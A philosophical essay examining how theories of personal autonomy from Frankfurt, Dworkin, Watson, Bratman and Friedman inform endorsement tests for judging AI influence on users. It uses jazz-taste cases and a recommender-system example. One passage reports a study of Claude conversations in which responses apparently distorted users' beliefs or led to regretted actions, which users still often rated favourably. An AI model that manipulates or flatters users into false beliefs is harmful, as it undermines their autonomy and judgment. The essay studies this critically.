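# Theories of autonomy behind endorsement tests of AI influence

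## What an endorsement test asks

An endorsement test is a rule for judging an influence on someone's beliefs or desires by whether that person accepts the change, or would accept it under stated conditions. It appeals mainly because it leaves the judgment to the person whose desires changed. A rule against changing anyone's desires would condemn much of ordinary life, since parents, teachers, advertisers and friends all change what people want. A list of permitted desires would impose someone else's values.

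Endorsement tests matter for AI because many people now turn to chatbots for advice, company and help with decisions, and the companies that build these systems need some way to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence. Their philosophical background is the older theory of personal autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes personal autonomy as the capacity to live by motives that one takes as one's own and that do not come from manipulation or other distorting forces. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive someone's own, and anyone who applies an endorsement test faces that disagreement almost immediately.

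### The line in Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains a short endorsement test. The AI company Anthropic published the document in January 2026 to set out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models, and uses it to train them. A passage on flattery and excessive engagement gives this rule: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is a user who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The document treats the case differently if the user has expressed a wish to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is not in the user's interest. The appeal to interest goes beyond endorsement, since people can endorse things that are bad for them.

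The coding example is easy because every version of the user would probably give the same answer. A harder case is a student who wants to learn to program, starts letting Claude write the assignments, and a year later no longer cares about learning. The student is now content with this reliance but would have objected to it a year earlier. A better-informed version of the student, who knew what the missing skill would have been worth, might endorse the reliance or object to it. The phrase "a person" fits all of these versions, and the rule doesn't specify which one's endorsement counts.

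An endorsement test also leaves open what the student has to endorse. It could be the present wish to delegate, the way that wish formed, or the result it has led to, such as a finished degree and a job that needs no programming. A student could easily accept one of these and reject another. For example, they could be glad of the job and still resent an app that offered a complete answer every time they paused to think.

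The phrase "on reflection" also leaves the conditions open. It might mean a minute's pause or a week away from the product, with or without an explanation of how the product works. Askell and colleagues are more specific elsewhere in the document, where they define deception as trying to give someone a false belief that the person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. They also treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude expects the person to be upset on learning of the influence. Both of these tests concern the method, whereas the line on reliance seems to concern the person's resulting state. The two can differ, since a user could be upset to learn of a method and still gladly keep the belief it produced.

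This looseness is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and they use ethical words in their ordinary sense. That may be enough for a model deciding what to do in a conversation, but a researcher who wants to measure acceptable influence needs more, because they have to decide whom to ask, what to ask about, and when.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

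Three cases from the literature on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, show how much depends on these decisions. Each case describes a person who ends up loving jazz.

Daniel is bored by jazz at first and falls asleep during part of a concert that a jazz-loving friend takes him to. But he suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and he gradually comes to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and makes its members love it too, using coercive psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs. Finley has no view of jazz. A recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video on a platform, shows Finley many clips about the joys of jazz, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

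Most people find Daniel's change unobjectionable and Elsa's disturbing. Finley's is harder to judge, because nobody coerced Finley, who could have closed the app at any time, but Finley did not set out to love jazz, and the platform's owner had commercial reasons to keep Finley watching. The taste is harmless and the same in all three cases, so the difference must lie in how it came about or in each person's attitude towards it.

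All three say they are glad to love jazz, so Elsa passes a test based on the person's present view of the result, just as Daniel does. She would presumably fail a test based on whether she would have agreed to the drugs before she joined. But the earlier person is not always a safe judge. Daniel used to be bored by jazz, and if his boredom had settled the matter, he would have missed something he now values.

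At least one published proposal for AI systems does choose among these persons. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model the interaction between a user and an AI system as a trajectory $\tau$, which records the state of the world, the user's preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions from time $0$ to time $T$. Their constraint of "reflective endorsement" is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

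where $\theta_T$ stands for the user's preferences at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ for the user's dissatisfaction with the whole trajectory from that standpoint, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ for the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high when the later user would prefer some readily available revision of what happened. So the judge is the later person and the object is the course of events. The conditions stay open: Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that how to elicit the judgment, and which parts of the trajectory to treat as revisable, are normative choices in need of further work.

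If the cult did its work thoroughly, Elsa has no complaint at time $T$, so she satisfies this constraint. Kanwal and Tran add two others: a cap on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences relative to a baseline, and a requirement that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind those preferences. Either might exclude a case like Elsa's. But neither is an endorsement test, so if they exclude her case, the later person's endorsement is not what distinguishes Elsa from Daniel.

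On a more hopeful view, people can tell good influence from bad when they look back. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define manipulation as covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making, and they report a version of this view from the work of Susser and colleagues. On this account, people persuaded by open argument understand how and why their beliefs changed, and so they authentically endorse the new ones. Manipulated people feel "played" when they reflect, and cannot make sense of their own motives. But the account also allows that manipulated people may not be aware of any change at all, so Elsa may never feel played. To rule out her endorsement, a tester has to specify that she learns what the cult did, or that she judges by standards the cult did not give her, and needs a theory to justify either condition.

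### The distinctions the theories use

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom in this sense is the ability to act without internal or external constraints and, on some accounts, with enough resources to make one's desires effective. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are independent and authentic. Elsa may be free to attend any concert in the city and still lack autonomy if her desire to go is not authentically her own.

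Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, is also a separate matter. Jazz may do Elsa a lot of good, and Daniel's new hobby may ruin him financially. A finding that an AI system left its users happier, or some of them worse off, therefore does not show whether it respected their autonomy.

Autonomy can also be a property of a whole person or of one trait. The encyclopedia's example is the addicted smoker, who governs most of life competently but cannot control this one habit. Endorsement tests are usually local, since they concern a particular desire or belief. A related distinction is between basic autonomy, the status that most adults have as responsible people able to speak for themselves, and ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully reaches. This distinction matters for test design because a test that hardly any ordinary desire could pass describes an ideal, and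 failing it is weak evidence that an AI system did something wrong.

Theories of autonomy commonly combine competence conditions with authenticity conditions. Competence requires capacities such as rational thought and self-control, and the absence of debilitating illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires a person acts on are their own, which theorists often explain as the capacity to reflect on those desires and endorse them. An endorsement test checks authenticity but assumes competence, and that assumption can be wrong. For example, if Elsa approves while the drugs are still working, we learn very little from her approval.

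Theories of autonomy also differ on whether the content of a desire matters. On a procedural account, any desire can be autonomous if the person came to hold it, or reflects on it, in the right way. Substantive accounts exclude some desires or ways of life regardless of the procedure, typically those that hand control of one's choices to someone else. Critics object that substantive accounts give up neutrality about how to live and reserve the word "autonomous" for lives the theorist approves of. Defenders reply that a purely procedural account cannot explain why autonomy is worth having.

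This dispute also arises with chatbot use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users called the model "Master" and asked its permission for routine decisions. On a strict substantive account, this deference would count against their autonomy even if they had thought it through. Sharma and colleagues are closer to the procedural view. They hold that deference is not a problem in itself but becomes one when it leads to distorted beliefs, value judgments that are not authentically the user's, or actions out of line with the user's values.

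Structural accounts hold that autonomy depends only on how a person's attitudes relate to one another now, while historical accounts hold that it also depends on how those attitudes came about. Suppose that Daniel and Elsa end up with exactly the same attitudes, including the same pride in their taste and the same wish to keep it. A structural theorist must give the same verdict on both, but a historical theorist need not, because the two may have acquired their attitudes in different ways.

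Finally, endorsement can be actual or hypothetical. Actual endorsement is something a person does or feels, which an observer can try to record. Hypothetical endorsement is what the person would accept if certain things were true, which an observer has to infer. The word "would" in the constitution's line means that it refers to hypothetical endorsement, so a user's present contentment is not enough to determine whether a given reliance is acceptable.

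### Three families of theory

Hierarchical accounts, associated with the philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, explain autonomy by people's attitudes towards their own desires. One such attitude is what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a person's wish that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act. On these accounts, autonomy depends on whether the actual person endorses the desire itself.

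In historical accounts, including those of John Christman and Alfred Mele, autonomy also depends on how a desire came about. Christman asks whether the person would feel and judge the desire to be alien in light of its history. Mele asks whether the desire arose in a way that bypassed the person's capacity to assess and control it.

Full-information accounts give authority to what a person would want if they were informed and thinking clearly. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi developed different versions. These accounts are primarily theories of rational preference or of a person's good. In Railton's version, the informed self is an ideal advisor who tells the actual person what they should want.

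### When a measure counts as evidence

Researchers cannot observe any of these facts directly. They have ratings, survey answers, choices, and things people happen to say. A theory justifies using one of these as a proxy when it gives reason to treat the measure as evidence of the kind of endorsement the theory describes. The theory has to identify a fact, such as that Elsa would still accept her love of jazz after learning how she came by it. There must also be a reason to expect the measure to differ depending on whether that fact holds.

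Satisfaction is the main thing to guard against. Write $E$ for the fact that matters, $S$ for the person's being satisfied, and $M$ for the measurement. A useful proxy should meet the condition

$$P(M \mid E, S) > P(M \mid \text{not } E, S).$$

Among people who are already satisfied, the measure should appear more often in those who endorse the influence than in those who do not. A five-star rating for a jazz playlist fails this test because Elsa and Daniel both give five stars, so the rating can't be used to distinguish them. Ratings and endorsement could still be correlated across a whole population, since satisfied people may well endorse more often than dissatisfied people do.

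Real ratings show the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues ran an AI classifier on more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, to find those with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users approved of all three kinds more often than the baseline, and also of interactions where the transcript suggested that they had actually adopted a false belief. Approval was well below the baseline where users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

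A thumbs up probably reflects how the conversation seemed to the user at the time, though users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Approval was low for regretted actions partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret. The high ratings do not show that these users would reject the influence on reflection. Sharma and colleagues allow that some people may have a robust desire to defer. A thumbs up is consistent with having that desire and with lacking it, so it is a poor proxy for endorsement on any of the three theories.

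Some of the regretful users said things like "it wasn't me". This is more promising evidence because these users were disowning the action, not just complaining about how it turned out. But the absence of such statements proves little. In about 50 cases where users had adopted elaborate false beliefs, most expressed continued belief and no regret, and the method could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation.

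Asking people outright can influence their answers. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which stated preferences shift with the wording and order of questions, and with whether people choose, rate or price the options. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Inviting Finley to reflect on the recommender system may therefore produce an attitude that Finley did not have before the interview. That would spoil the measurement on a theory that gives authority to Finley's existing attitudes, but it need not on a full-information theory, provided the interview left Finley better informed and thinking more clearly.

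## Endorsement as a higher-order attitude

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt and Dworkin began the modern discussion of personal autonomy in the 1970s with hierarchical accounts, developed to work out which decisions deserve protection from paternalistic interference. They held that a decision deserves protection when it comes from the person's own values and commitments. Suppose that a friend hides cigarettes from two smokers, one who is trying to quit and one who has thought about smoking and decided to carry on. The friend blocks something both of them want, but this seems less serious for the first smoker, because only the second wants to be a person who acts on the desire to smoke.

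### Frankfurt's four terms

Frankfurt set out his version in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. He argued that persons differ from other creatures that have desires and make choices in the structure of their will, whereas the traditional answer is rationality. He described this structure with four terms, which lecture notes from Pomona College define.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette or go for a run. A person can have many conflicting first-order desires at once. The person's will is the one that moves them to act. If a smoker wants both to smoke and to stop, and then lights up, the desire to smoke is the smoker's will, whatever the smoker thinks of it.

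A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, contrasts "A wants to X" with "A wants to want to X". A second-order volition is the more specific desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt distinguished second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it. The doctor wants to want the drug, so he has a second-order desire. But he doesn't want to take the drug, so he has no second-order volition in favour of the craving. In an endorsement test, people could likewise answer yes to "Are you glad you feel this?" and no to "Do you want this to determine what you do?" Frankfurt's theory is mainly about the second question.

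Frankfurt held that second-order volitions, rather than second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person. He called a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". On this account, all nonhuman animals, all young children and some adults are wantons. A wanton may be good at reasoning about how to get what it wants, but it has no preference about which of its desires leads it to act.

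### Three addicts

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three people with the same addiction. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to. He wants the second desire to determine what he does, but he acts on the first. If freedom is simply doing what one wants, he acts freely, since he did want the drug. Frankfurt thought this definition left something out. The unwilling addict can intelligibly say that what moves him is "a force other than his own", because he sides with his desire not to take the drug.

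The wanton addict has the same craving and may have the same conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them moves him. He takes neither side, so acting on the craving is not a defeat for him. Frankfurt concluded that the wanton also lacks free will, though in his case because he has no second-order volitions for his will to match.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt argues that this addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he approved of it. But Frankfurt also holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him.

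This sounds contradictory, and Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt relied on two conceptions of freedom. On the "avoidability" conception, people are free if they have the will they want and could have had a different one. On the "want-satisfaction" conception, they only need to have the will they want. The willing addict is free only in the want-satisfaction sense, and Rostbøll argues that Frankfurt's later work drops the avoidability conception.

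An endorsement test based on Frankfurt's account also measures whether a person's wants are satisfied, so it can't show that the person is able to stop. In *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, Sripada (2017) describes both addicts as lacking control over their actions but differing in whether those actions express who they are. If a heavy user of a product wants to be one, the test gives the same result whether or not they could give it up.

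Rostbøll also doubts that the willing addict is free in any sense worth having. The addict may believe that he takes the drug only because he approves of taking it, when in fact he came to approve because he could not resist. In that case, the desire being assessed has produced the endorsement. Following the philosopher Richard Double, Rostbøll further asks whether the addict knows his own mental states, whether he can set aside his inclination towards the drug and assess his desires critically, and whether he has noticed that the drug will probably shorten his life and that he wants a long life more than he wants the drug. These questions concern the addict's competence, which an endorsement test assumes.

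### Dworkin's condition and his change of mind

Dworkin's early account included a condition on how the higher-order attitude came about. His formula in 1976 was

$$\text{autonomy} = \text{authenticity} + \text{procedural independence}.$$

Authenticity here means that a person identifies with the motives they act on, much as in Frankfurt's account. Procedural independence means that this identification did not result from manipulation, deception or something similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* quote Dworkin's explanation that a person lacks autonomy if others have influenced their identification so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice".

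Dworkin's condition does not require people to be independent in what they choose. A nun who obeys her superior in everything can satisfy it if she came to value obedience through her own reflection. It excludes a nun whose superiors deceived her into valuing obedience, even if her life and present attitudes are otherwise the same.

But parents and teachers decisively influence how people reflect, and we mostly think of the resulting choices as those people's own. If we can only tell a disqualifying influence from an ordinary one by asking whether we would call the choice the person's own, we have to know the answer before we apply the condition. The condition works well enough for hypnosis and lies, where almost everyone agrees, but it gives little help with advertising or a persuasive friend.

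By 1988 Dworkin had dropped the requirement that autonomous people actually identify with their motives. On his revised account, people are autonomous if they can change their preferences in light of uncompelled reflection and act on those preferences. A smoker who dislikes smoking and could quit after thinking it over now counts as autonomous, even while still smoking. The willing addict presumably doesn't, because his approval makes no difference to what he is able to do.

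An advantage of this change is that people can no longer become autonomous by giving in. Suppose the unwilling addict tires of hating his craving and starts to like it. On the 1976 formula he gains authenticity, although he is no more able to resist the drug than before. On the 1988 account nothing important has changed, because he still cannot act on any other preference.

The revised theory hardly supports an endorsement test. If autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and revise them, a person's present approval of a desire is neither necessary nor sufficient for autonomy. A tester would have to find out whether the person could change the desire if they came to disapprove of it. Approval is poor evidence of that ability, since people seldom try to change desires they approve of.

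### Why the second-order desire doesn't need a third

If a desire becomes a person's own because they endorse it through a higher-order desire, what makes that higher-order desire their own? Watson (1975) raised this question for Frankfurt in *Free Agency*, asking whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order volitions. A smoker might have second-order volitions in favour of both the desire to quit and the desire to smoke, and not care which volition prevails.

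To see the structure of the problem, write $O(d)$ for "desire $d$ is the person's own", and let each $d_{n+1}$ be a desire that endorses $d_n$. If a desire can be the person's own only when the desire that endorses it is also their own, then

$$O(d_1) \Rightarrow O(d_2) \Rightarrow O(d_3) \Rightarrow \cdots$$

and nobody owns any desire without an infinite series of endorsements. The series stops if we drop the requirement that $d_2$ be the person's own. But then a desire gets its special status from another desire that may be just as alien to the person as a craving. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the *ab initio* problem: autonomy seems to begin with something for which the person is not autonomous.

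Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971 and answered that a person can end the series without arbitrariness by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question about them remains. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission of defeat. If being decisive only means refusing to go any higher, the refusal doesn't explain why the desire is the person's own. If the commitment itself explains this, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because people can commit directly to a course of action.

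In the later paper *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt compared settling on a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the result forever, but at some point they accept the answer without reservation because they believe any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there isn't arbitrary, since they have no remaining conflict or doubt. Likewise, a person who has considered a desire and settled on it without reservation has a reason not to look for a third-order desire.

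A sum has a correct answer regardless of how confident the person is, and others can check whether people who feel this confident are usually right. Frankfurt doesn't think desires are like this. He argues in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005) that things are important to a person only through what that person cares about, so there is no external answer for the decision to match. The comparison does show that stopping can be reasonable from the person's own point of view. It is much less clear that it shows the resulting commitment is authentic, since a thoroughly indoctrinated person may also have no doubts left.

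A further problem with decisions, which Rostbøll credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that people can make a decision and not identify with it. Frankfurt then replaced decision with "satisfaction". In his sense, people are satisfied with a higher-order desire when they have no interest in changing it and feel no restlessness or resistance when it has its effect. Satisfaction is the absence of certain attitudes rather than an additional attitude, so there is nothing for a still higher desire to endorse.

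I think this stops the regress, but Rostbøll points out how much the satisfied person now resembles the wanton, who does not care about his will, since being satisfied does not require doing, thinking or adopting anything. Frankfurt replied that the absence of restlessness must be reflective, meaning it comes from the person's understanding and evaluation of their own condition. Rostbøll doesn't see how people can evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it, and taking a stance is what led to the regress.

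Perhaps Frankfurt could answer that there is an ordinary difference between someone who has considered a desire and found nothing to object to, and someone who has never considered it. Neither has a third-order desire, but only the first has reflected. But this answer makes autonomy depend on how the satisfaction arose, which a purely structural account is supposed to avoid. Rostbøll similarly concludes that we need to know how a person came to be satisfied.

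Satisfaction may also be too much to require. On Frankfurt's view, ambivalent people have no settled position that they identify with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports objections from Edwina Barvosa-Carter and Marina Oshana, who argue that ambivalence is normal for people who have inherited conflicting traditions or who live in a racist society. A daughter of immigrants may, for good reasons, both want and not want to be moved by her family's expectations. It would be odd to treat her as less autonomous than someone who has never noticed a conflict. An endorsement test should therefore allow mixed answers without automatically counting them as failures.

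### Why a higher-order desire should settle the matter

Even without a regress, Frankfurt has to explain why a desire about desires has more authority than other desires. Watson objected that second-order volitions are just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". He proposed that the important division is between what people desire and what they value.

Watson uses "valuing" something to mean judging it good or worthwhile, and people can desire things they don't value at all. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child and a losing squash player who wants to smash a racquet into the opponent's face. Neither sees any good in the violence, even good that is outweighed. A person's values are the ends and principles that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good and defensible life. People act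 unfreely when their desires move them independently of these values, as when a kleptomaniac steals while seeing no good in it.

On this account, people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they prefer. If they conclude that they should visit a friend, they will also want their desire to visit to move them to act. This second-order volition follows from the value judgment and has no authority of its own.

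Watson also answers the objection that values are open to the same challenge. A person can reject one value only from the standpoint of other values they still hold. Nobody can step back from all their values at once, because that would leave no standpoint from which to reject anything. This is a better stopping point than a bare decision, but it supports only the authority of a person's values as a whole. Any particular value may still be there for bad reasons.

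Watson describes two ways people can mistake something else for their values. Some desires temporarily change a person's judgment, so that they think the object worthwhile only during the craving and regret that judgment afterwards. Other attitudes come from upbringing alone. Someone raised to think divorce wicked may still feel that it is, and feel guilty at the thought of it, while no longer seeing any reason to stay married. Watson classes this aversion with desires, even though the person expresses it in the language of values. Both cases make it harder to tell what someone values from what they say at one moment.

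Bratman proposed a different source of authority, which he calls self-governing policies. These are standing intentions about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. For example, a man with a bad temper may have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge. The wish may remain strong, but when he considers how to answer an insulting email, he does not count the pleasure of revenge in favour of any reply. Such a policy has authority because it connects his plans this year with his plans last year and helps to make his life the life of a single agent, which a passing second-order desire does not do.

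Bratman's proposal explains why a settled commitment should count for more than a mood. But a policy can organise a life just as well if the person acquired it in a bad way. Elsa may well have a firm policy of treating jazz as a reason to rearrange her week, and it may give her life more unity than before. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Bratman with Frankfurt as a "structural" hierarchical theorist, in contrast with the "procedural" approach of Dworkin, Christman and Mele.

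Irving Thalberg objected that hierarchical theories give the higher parts of the self a priority that nobody has justified. Marilyn Friedman argued that it begs the question to put a "true self" at the top of the hierarchy, as if socialization had affected only the desires below. Both worried that upbringing may have shaped a person's reflective judgment more than any other part of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that higher-order judgments are often rationalizations.

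Suppose a woman grew up learning that a good wife puts her husband's career first. She accepts this principle whenever she thinks about it, and she wishes her recurring desire for a job of her own would go away. A hierarchical theorist has to treat that desire as not truly hers. Friedman objects that the desire may reflect who she is better than the principle does, since her family and church spent years teaching her the principle. Her frustration may be the best evidence she has that something is wrong.

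A defender of reflection can point out that society also shapes first-order desires, so a frustrated longing has no better claim to be authentic than a considered principle. Friedman can accept this, because her "integration" model requires desires of different orders to fit together and lets neither level automatically overrule the other. A principle can correct a desire, and persistent frustration can be a reason to revise a principle. A disadvantage of the model is that it gives no clear result while the levels still conflict, but I think this describes the woman's situation more accurately than the claim that her principle settles the question.

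To apply procedural independence to this woman, Dworkin would need an account of which kinds of upbringing leave a person's reflection independent. The condition seems suited to her case because it concerns influences on reflection, but her upbringing was not a single episode of deception or hypnosis, and she had no earlier reflective standards for her family to distort.

The difficulty may affect every theory that gives one part of a person authority over the rest. In *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, Whittingham counts Watson's view as hierarchical too, because it gives that authority to values instead of higher-order desires. She argues that hierarchical theories don't explain how the privileged part comes to govern the others. In her alternative, autonomy is a matter of degree because it depends on how broad and rich a range of considerations a person brings to a decision.

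### What it means to identify with a desire

The word "identify" is ambiguous, which is a problem for all of these accounts. Identifying with a trait can mean acknowledging that one has it or approving of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a dilemma. If acknowledging is enough, the unwilling addict identifies with his craving, because he knows he has it. If approval is necessary, ordinary imperfect people fail to identify with much of their own character. For example, a man may regret his impatience and still be an impatient man, responsible for what he does out of impatience.

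Frankfurt answered that identification is acceptance, rather than either of these. In a reply to Watson, summarised in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, he explains that people can identify with a desire without approving of it, or while considering it trivial. In his 2005 lectures he describes acceptance as being willing to have a desire represent oneself. People may accept a desire with "welcoming approval" or "in weary resignation". Acceptance is the default condition for most desires, and it is so ordinary that people seldom notice it.

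A person can also reject a desire. Frankfurt imagines suddenly having a desire to kill his son, whom he loves. He acknowledges the desire, but it horrifies him, and he does everything he can to keep it from affecting him. He does not count it as a reason at all, and thinks it would be absurd to say that he has a weak reason to kill his son that stronger reasons outweigh. The impatient man, by contrast, accepts his impatience as his own, even though he would prefer to have less of it.

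This largely resolves the dilemma, but it makes acceptance a weak condition. Suppose a man has spent years trying to stop gambling and finally gives up. He still doesn't approve of gambling, but he no longer resists the desire and says that this is who he is. If his resignation amounts to a willingness for the desire to represent him, he now identifies with it on Frankfurt's account, though most people would not say that he endorses his gambling.

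Anyone who bases an endorsement test on Frankfurt has to choose between his sense of "endorsement", which requires only acceptance, and the ordinary sense. When Anthropic's constitution refers to reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", the phrase naturally reads as some kind of approval, which is stricter than acceptance. Someone who is merely resigned to relying on a chatbot would fail the stricter test but might pass Frankfurt's. However, a user's lack of approval doesn't show that a habit is alien to them, since most of us accept some habits we don't admire.

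### Ruth's Sundays

The different versions have different implications when someone reflectively endorses a habit but cares about something that pulls her away from it. Ruth works every Sunday. After thinking about it, she believes this is the best use of the day, and she wants her desire to work to be the one that moves her. But on many Sundays she closes her laptop after an hour and goes to see her elderly father, because she cares about him. She doesn't judge the visits to be best, all things considered, because her sister is with him anyway and Ruth has deadlines.

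| Version | What makes a motive Ruth's own | Result for the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | Her second-order volition | They go against the will she wants, as with the unwilling addict |
| Frankfurt, satisfaction | A higher-order desire that she has no wish to change | No clear answer if she is restless about her wish to work |
| Watson, 1975 | Her judgment of what is most worth doing | Unfree, if she is unable to act on that judgment |
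| Bratman | Her policies about what to treat as a reason | They go against her policy, unless she also has a policy of giving weight to her father |
| Friedman | The fit between desires at all levels | They may be hers, and may be a reason to revise the habit |
| Dworkin, 1976 | Identification that she formed independently | Not authentic, because she identifies with working |
| Dworkin, 1988 | Her capacity to reflect and revise | No direct verdict, since autonomy depends on whether she could change |

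Comparing Ruth's love for her father to a drug craving seems wrong, and Frankfurt came to agree about such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes describe his example of a mother who acts on her need for a relationship with her child against her own judgment of what would be best, and who may be glad to find herself doing so. Frankfurt also imagines concluding that it was undesirable to seek his own children's well-being. He expects that he would go on loving them anyway, and he denies that he would be alienated from that love.

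His 2005 account of caring explains why. People who care about something want to go on wanting it, and they would feel it as a lapse if the desire faded. A person who merely wants something, such as to flick away a crumb, may not mind if the desire disappears. If Ruth would be dismayed to wake up one Sunday with no wish to see her father, she has a higher-order attitude in favour of that wish. Unlike Frankfurt's doctor, who is interested in a craving and wants to feel it without acting on it, Ruth is committed to her father. So even within a hierarchical theory, her endorsement of Sunday work is only one of her higher-order attitudes, and it needn't be the most important.

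Watson's original theory has more trouble here, because it identifies what a person stands for with what the person judges best. In a 1987 paper, *Free Action and Free Will*, he conceded that this was too rationalistic, since people can fully embrace a course of action they do not judge best. Agnieszka Jaworska also gives caring a central place. According to the encyclopedia's notes, she holds that caring organises a person's emotions well enough to make the person a self that can govern itself, but that caring alone is not enough to express autonomy in a particular choice. On that view, Ruth's love for her father is part of who she is, but whether each visit is an exercise of autonomy remains open.

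I think the answer depends on how Ruth feels after the visits, which the description has left out so far. If she comes home resentful, feels that guilt drove her there, and would be relieved to stop feeling guilty, Frankfurt's 1971 verdict is plausible. It is not plausible if she comes home glad that she went and slightly amused at her plans for the day. In both cases she would sincerely say that she endorses her habit of working on Sundays, so a tester who asked only about the habit would not find out which case was hers.

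### The verdict on Elsa and Finley

In hierarchical theories like Frankfurt's, the endorsement that counts is the actual person's present endorsement of a motive, meaning a desire considered as something that moves them to act. It is not an endorsement of the process that led to the desire or of the results of acting on it, so someone can regret those results and still want to be moved by the desire. Dworkin's 1976 formula involves the same person, time and object, but also requires the person's reflection to be procedurally independent.

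Elsa passes Frankfurt's test because she loves jazz, wants that love to move her, and has no reluctance about it. Frankfurt holds that the origin of a person's attitudes doesn't affect whether they are the person's own, so the cult's methods are irrelevant to this verdict. She would fail only if she had some remaining reluctance, for example if she sat through concerts wishing she didn't enjoy them.

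On Dworkin's 1976 formula, Elsa fails if the drugs and coercion also produced her approval of her new taste, as they probably did. But his condition applies to a person's reflection and not directly to the first-order desire. Suppose Elsa, like Daniel, had long wished to love jazz, and the cult changed her taste but not her reflective judgment. Then she identifies with the desire for reasons she had before she joined, and she passes, even though she acquired the taste just as coercively. On the 1988 version, whether she passes depends on whether she can still reconsider her love of jazz and act on a different conclusion. The cult may have taken that ability away, but we can't tell from her enthusiasm whether it did.

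Finley's result depends on which desire the test is about. The recommender system may have left Finley with both a love of jazz and a desire to keep watching clips late into the night. Finley could be wholehearted about the music, like a willing addict, and hate the scrolling, like an unwilling one. Asking only whether Finley is happy with the platform would not distinguish between these attitudes.

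Finley may never have thought about whether to be moved by the love of jazz itself. Finley would then have no second-order volition about jazz on Frankfurt's 1971 account, and so would neither endorse nor reject the desire. Acceptance is the default on Frankfurt's later account, so Finley passes the test without having considered the matter, unless Frankfurt requires the satisfaction to be reflective.

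Once Finley reflects and approves, the remaining doubt is whether the approval meets Dworkin's condition. The clips were about the joys of jazz, so they probably influenced Finley's judgment of the music as well as the taste for it. An enthusiastic friend would have done the same, and few people would say the friend had undermined Finley's independence. The platform differs from the friend in its commercial motive and in how much of Finley's attention it could direct, but Dworkin's formula does not specify whether either difference disqualifies Finley's approval.

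## Measuring whether people accept their own motives

Frankfurt's test concerns whether the actual person now wants to be moved by a desire, so the proxy it justifies is that person's own current answer to a question that names the desire the AI system changed. Researchers shouldn't ask the question at the height of a craving, though, because, as Watson points out, a craving can briefly distort a person's judgment.

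### What to ask Finley

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Finley accepts the desire to watch jazz clips late into the night. Finley might be happy to be someone who does this or might wish the urge would go away, and could enjoy the clips equally and watch the same number in either case.

| Measure | Willing Finley | Reluctant Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the recommendations | Five stars | Five stars |
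| "Are you glad you discovered jazz?" | Yes | Yes |
| Time on the platform | Two hours a night | Two hours a night |
| "At midnight, do you want the urge to watch another clip to decide what you do?" | Yes | No |
| "If the urge faded, would you want it back?" | Yes | No |

The rating measures Finley's opinion of the recommender system, the question about jazz measures satisfaction with the outcome, and the hours measure behaviour. A useful proxy has to distinguish between people who are equally satisfied, and only the last two questions do. The question about the urge fading comes from Frankfurt's willing addict, who would try to renew his craving if it faded. It is stricter than Frankfurt's later standard of acceptance, since someone who has accepted a habit only out of resignation would probably not want it back. To measure acceptance, a researcher could instead ask whether Finley is still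 trying to resist the urge.

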